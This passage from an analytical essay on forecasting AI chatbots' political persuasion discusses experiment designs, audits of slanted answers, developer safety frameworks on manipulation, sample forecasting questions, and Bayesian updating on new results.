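The formula assumes that the effects of two AIs arguing opposite sides add up. Testing this takes four groups: one talks to an AI arguing for a policy, one to an AI arguing against it, one to both in random order, and one to neither. If the first AI moves people 8 points up and the second moves them 8 points down, the group that talks to both should end where it began. If that group ends 4 points up, the arguments for the policy hold up better against rebuttal, and the formula understates what that side gains. With a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably detecting a gap of 3 points would take about 2,200 people per group, or fewer if the researchers adjust for participants' initial opinions.

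Cost per vote is the indicator most likely to be quoted without its assumptions. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $75 per voter for chatbots, against $100 for traditional methods. That ranking depends on the unequal discounts discussed earlier. A figure from a randomised campaign that measures votes or stated votes near the election should outweigh any number of such calculations.

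The spending threshold is a tenth of the $1.9 billion spent on online political advertising in the 2024 American election cycle (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Crossing it would show that campaigns expected to reach many more people this way, but it would be weak evidence of how many people they persuaded. Some of the money would also go to fundraising.

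**Slanted answers.** An auditor could ask several chatbots the same questions about a contest and have raters from both parties judge each answer. The slant is the share of answers favouring one side minus the share favouring the other, which is how the formula defines one-sidedness. Large audits are feasible, as shown by an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections (Fortune 2025). Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, wants similar studies for every future election. Her colleague Cen suggests that chatbots should begin with fairly generic answers to political questions. That would also help auditors, because a test account would get roughly the same answers as a voter.

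An audit of text does not measure opinions, so it works best alongside an experiment with people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes one that others could repeat. In it, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals from a set of 65 with one of six leading models, none of which was instructed to persuade. A control group chatted about travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss an issue after reading balanced material. The two sets of changes tended to go in the same direction, but the control group showed no such pattern.

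On American political issues, the average participant's answers moved by 0.94 points in either direction on a 0 to 10 scale. Some of that is ordinary variation in how people answer. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, whereas deliberative polls had brought them closer together, but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). If a later run found that models had begun to move people away from the views they reach through deliberation, a forecaster should raise the one-sidedness term even if nobody had announced a change of instructions.

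### Numbers that deserve little weight

Ratings of how persuasive a text seems are easy to collect, but *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* acknowledges that higher ratings do not necessarily mean more persuasion. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. People in two pre-tests rated several messages as more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then measured whether four of the messages made people more willing to follow health guidelines. All four did better than no message, but none consistently beat the standard one across three studies. The most promising message lost its apparent advantage when the researchers retested it about two weeks later.

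Counts of AI-made content measure how much is published, not how often it is viewed. A network that publishes 100,000 posts with five readers each gets half as many views as a single post seen by a million people. Neither the number of posts nor the number of views measures whether anyone changed their mind.

Benchmarks in which one AI model tries to persuade another are useful for spotting changes between versions. But when Dementaviciute and colleagues compared such benchmarks, the benchmarks' rankings of the five most advanced models were, on average, unrelated to each other. A higher score on one benchmark should therefore barely change a forecast about voters.

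Election results are a poor indicator of AI persuasion. Suppose a candidate whose campaign used AI to text voters beats the final polls by 3 points. Polls often miss by that much without AI, and the campaign may also have had better volunteers or a weaker opponent. Under the generous assumptions used earlier for the Wisconsin court race, AI conversations added about 0.1 points among the people texted, too little to detect in a statewide result. A campaign can find effects that don't show up in the election result by withholding its messages from a random group of voters, as Acronym did with its advertisements.

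### Who is watching now

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the British government, includes the 19-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues in its published research. Repeating that study every year, with the same positions and scale, would supply the third indicator in the table. Velez and colleagues also cite the AI Trials Observatory, a review of randomised trials that Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released in November 2026 and intend to update. It covers how AI affects the accuracy of beliefs, so it would miss many experiments on votes and policies.

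Among the developers, Google has the most explicit threshold. The 17 April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and would likely cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result. A footnote explains that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google labels the level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially", so an outsider could not tell whether a shift of 13 or 20 points would count. For some other risks, Google also tracks a lower level of significant but not severe harm, but it has none for manipulation.

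In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google was releasing all the materials needed to repeat its studies with human participants, so outsiders can at least rerun the tests. A forecaster needs the studies' measure of whether a model succeeds in manipulating people, rather than their measure of how often it tries. King also says Google will next study audio, video and images, which matters because nearly all the evidence so far comes from text.

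xAI also assesses harmful manipulation under its own safety framework, as a capability that people could use for good or ill, but its published test is the codeword game between two models.

OpenAI now handles persuasion outside its *Preparedness Framework*, through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines in terms of mass death or injury and enormous economic damage. Its secondary list of research areas doesn't include persuasion either. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the company's reasons unconvincing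 and pointed out that the old "critical" level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such an ability could plausibly lead to severe harm.

The framework may change again, so forecasters should not write another question that depends on its categories. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

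Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic used more than 600 prompts to test whether election questions led its models to search the web. This checks whether answers are likely to be current, but it doesn't measure whether they are slanted.

### Three sample questions

Will an experiment published in 2027 find that one text conversation with an AI model moves agreement with policy positions by at least 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a neutral chat?

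- *Resolution:* The experiment must have at least 2,000 participants, cover at least ten issues, use a model available to the public, and measure opinion immediately. The average across all issues counts. If several experiments qualify, the largest decides. If none does, the question is void.
- *Starting probability:* 10%, because 20 points was the top of the range suggested for models with 100 times the training compute.

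Will the next field experiment on a steered assistant in ordinary use find an average effect of at least 0.09 standard deviations among everyone assigned to the assistant?

- *Resolution:* This means the first preregistered experiment published in 2027 or 2028 in which an assistant argues for a political position during at least four weeks of ordinary use, with at least 2,000 participants. The two-sided 95% interval must exclude zero. If no such experiment appears, the question is void, and a separate question should cover whether one will appear.
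- *Starting probability:* 27%. The threshold is a quarter of the 0.36 SD from an open conversation.

**Voters who ask.** Will at least 18% of American adults say in October 2028 that they use AI chatbots for election information?

- *Resolution:* The Pew Research Center's survey decides, if it repeats the wording that produced 8% in October 2026. Otherwise, the largest survey of a random sample of adults that month with an equivalent question decides.
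- *Starting probability:* 45%. Chatbot use is growing and presidential elections attract more interest than midterms, but the figure would have to more than double. At 18%, slanted answers could move an obscure ballot measure by about 1 point, on the assumptions used earlier.

A simple way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.01 if the answer is no and 0.81 if it is yes. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by saying 50% every time.

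### Updating on a surprising result

Suppose a new field experiment with a steered assistant finds an effect of 0.15 SD, with a standard error of 0.02. That effect is more than four times as large as the one in the eight-week study. How much should this result change a forecast?

The simplest approach compares two possibilities. Either steered assistants typically move their users by about 0.05 SD, or newer models and better methods have raised this to about 0.2 SD. Earlier estimates suggested that full exposure and persuasion training together would reach only about 0.1 SD, so the larger effect might start with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The rule for updating is:

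new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the effect is large / chance of this result if it is small)

An estimate of 0.15 is 2.5 standard errors below the large effect and 5 above the small one. If estimates are normally distributed around the true effect, 0.15 is nearly 12,000 times as likely under the large effect as under the small one, which raises the odds of the large effect from 1:9 to about 1,300:1.

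No single experiment deserves that much trust. Sampling error is only one reason why results differ. The issue, the participants and the assistant's instructions matter too, as the gap between Prolific and registered voters suggests. If effects typically vary between studies by 0.04 SD for such reasons, the combined standard error is √(0.02² + 0.04²) = 0.045. The ratio falls to 6.5, the new odds are 6.5 to 9, and the probability of the large effect is 42%. (The same assumptions produce the 27% starting probability in the second sample question.)

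The forecaster's expected effect on users rises from 0.065 to 0.113 SD, or from 1.6 to 2.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25. If a fifth of adults use the assistant and nobody argues the other side, the expected shift across all adults rises from about 0.3 to 0.6 points. If a different team then found the same result in an experiment on a different issue, the probability of the large effect would rise to 83%.

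Working through other possible results in advance can show that the hypotheses are poorly chosen. A result of 0.125 SD, halfway between the two values, would leave the odds unchanged. A result of 0.1 SD, three times what the eight-week study found, would still cut the probability of the large effect to about 2%. A forecaster who finds that absurd should add a third hypothesis, a typical effect of 0.1 SD, and assign it a starting probability before any new results come in.
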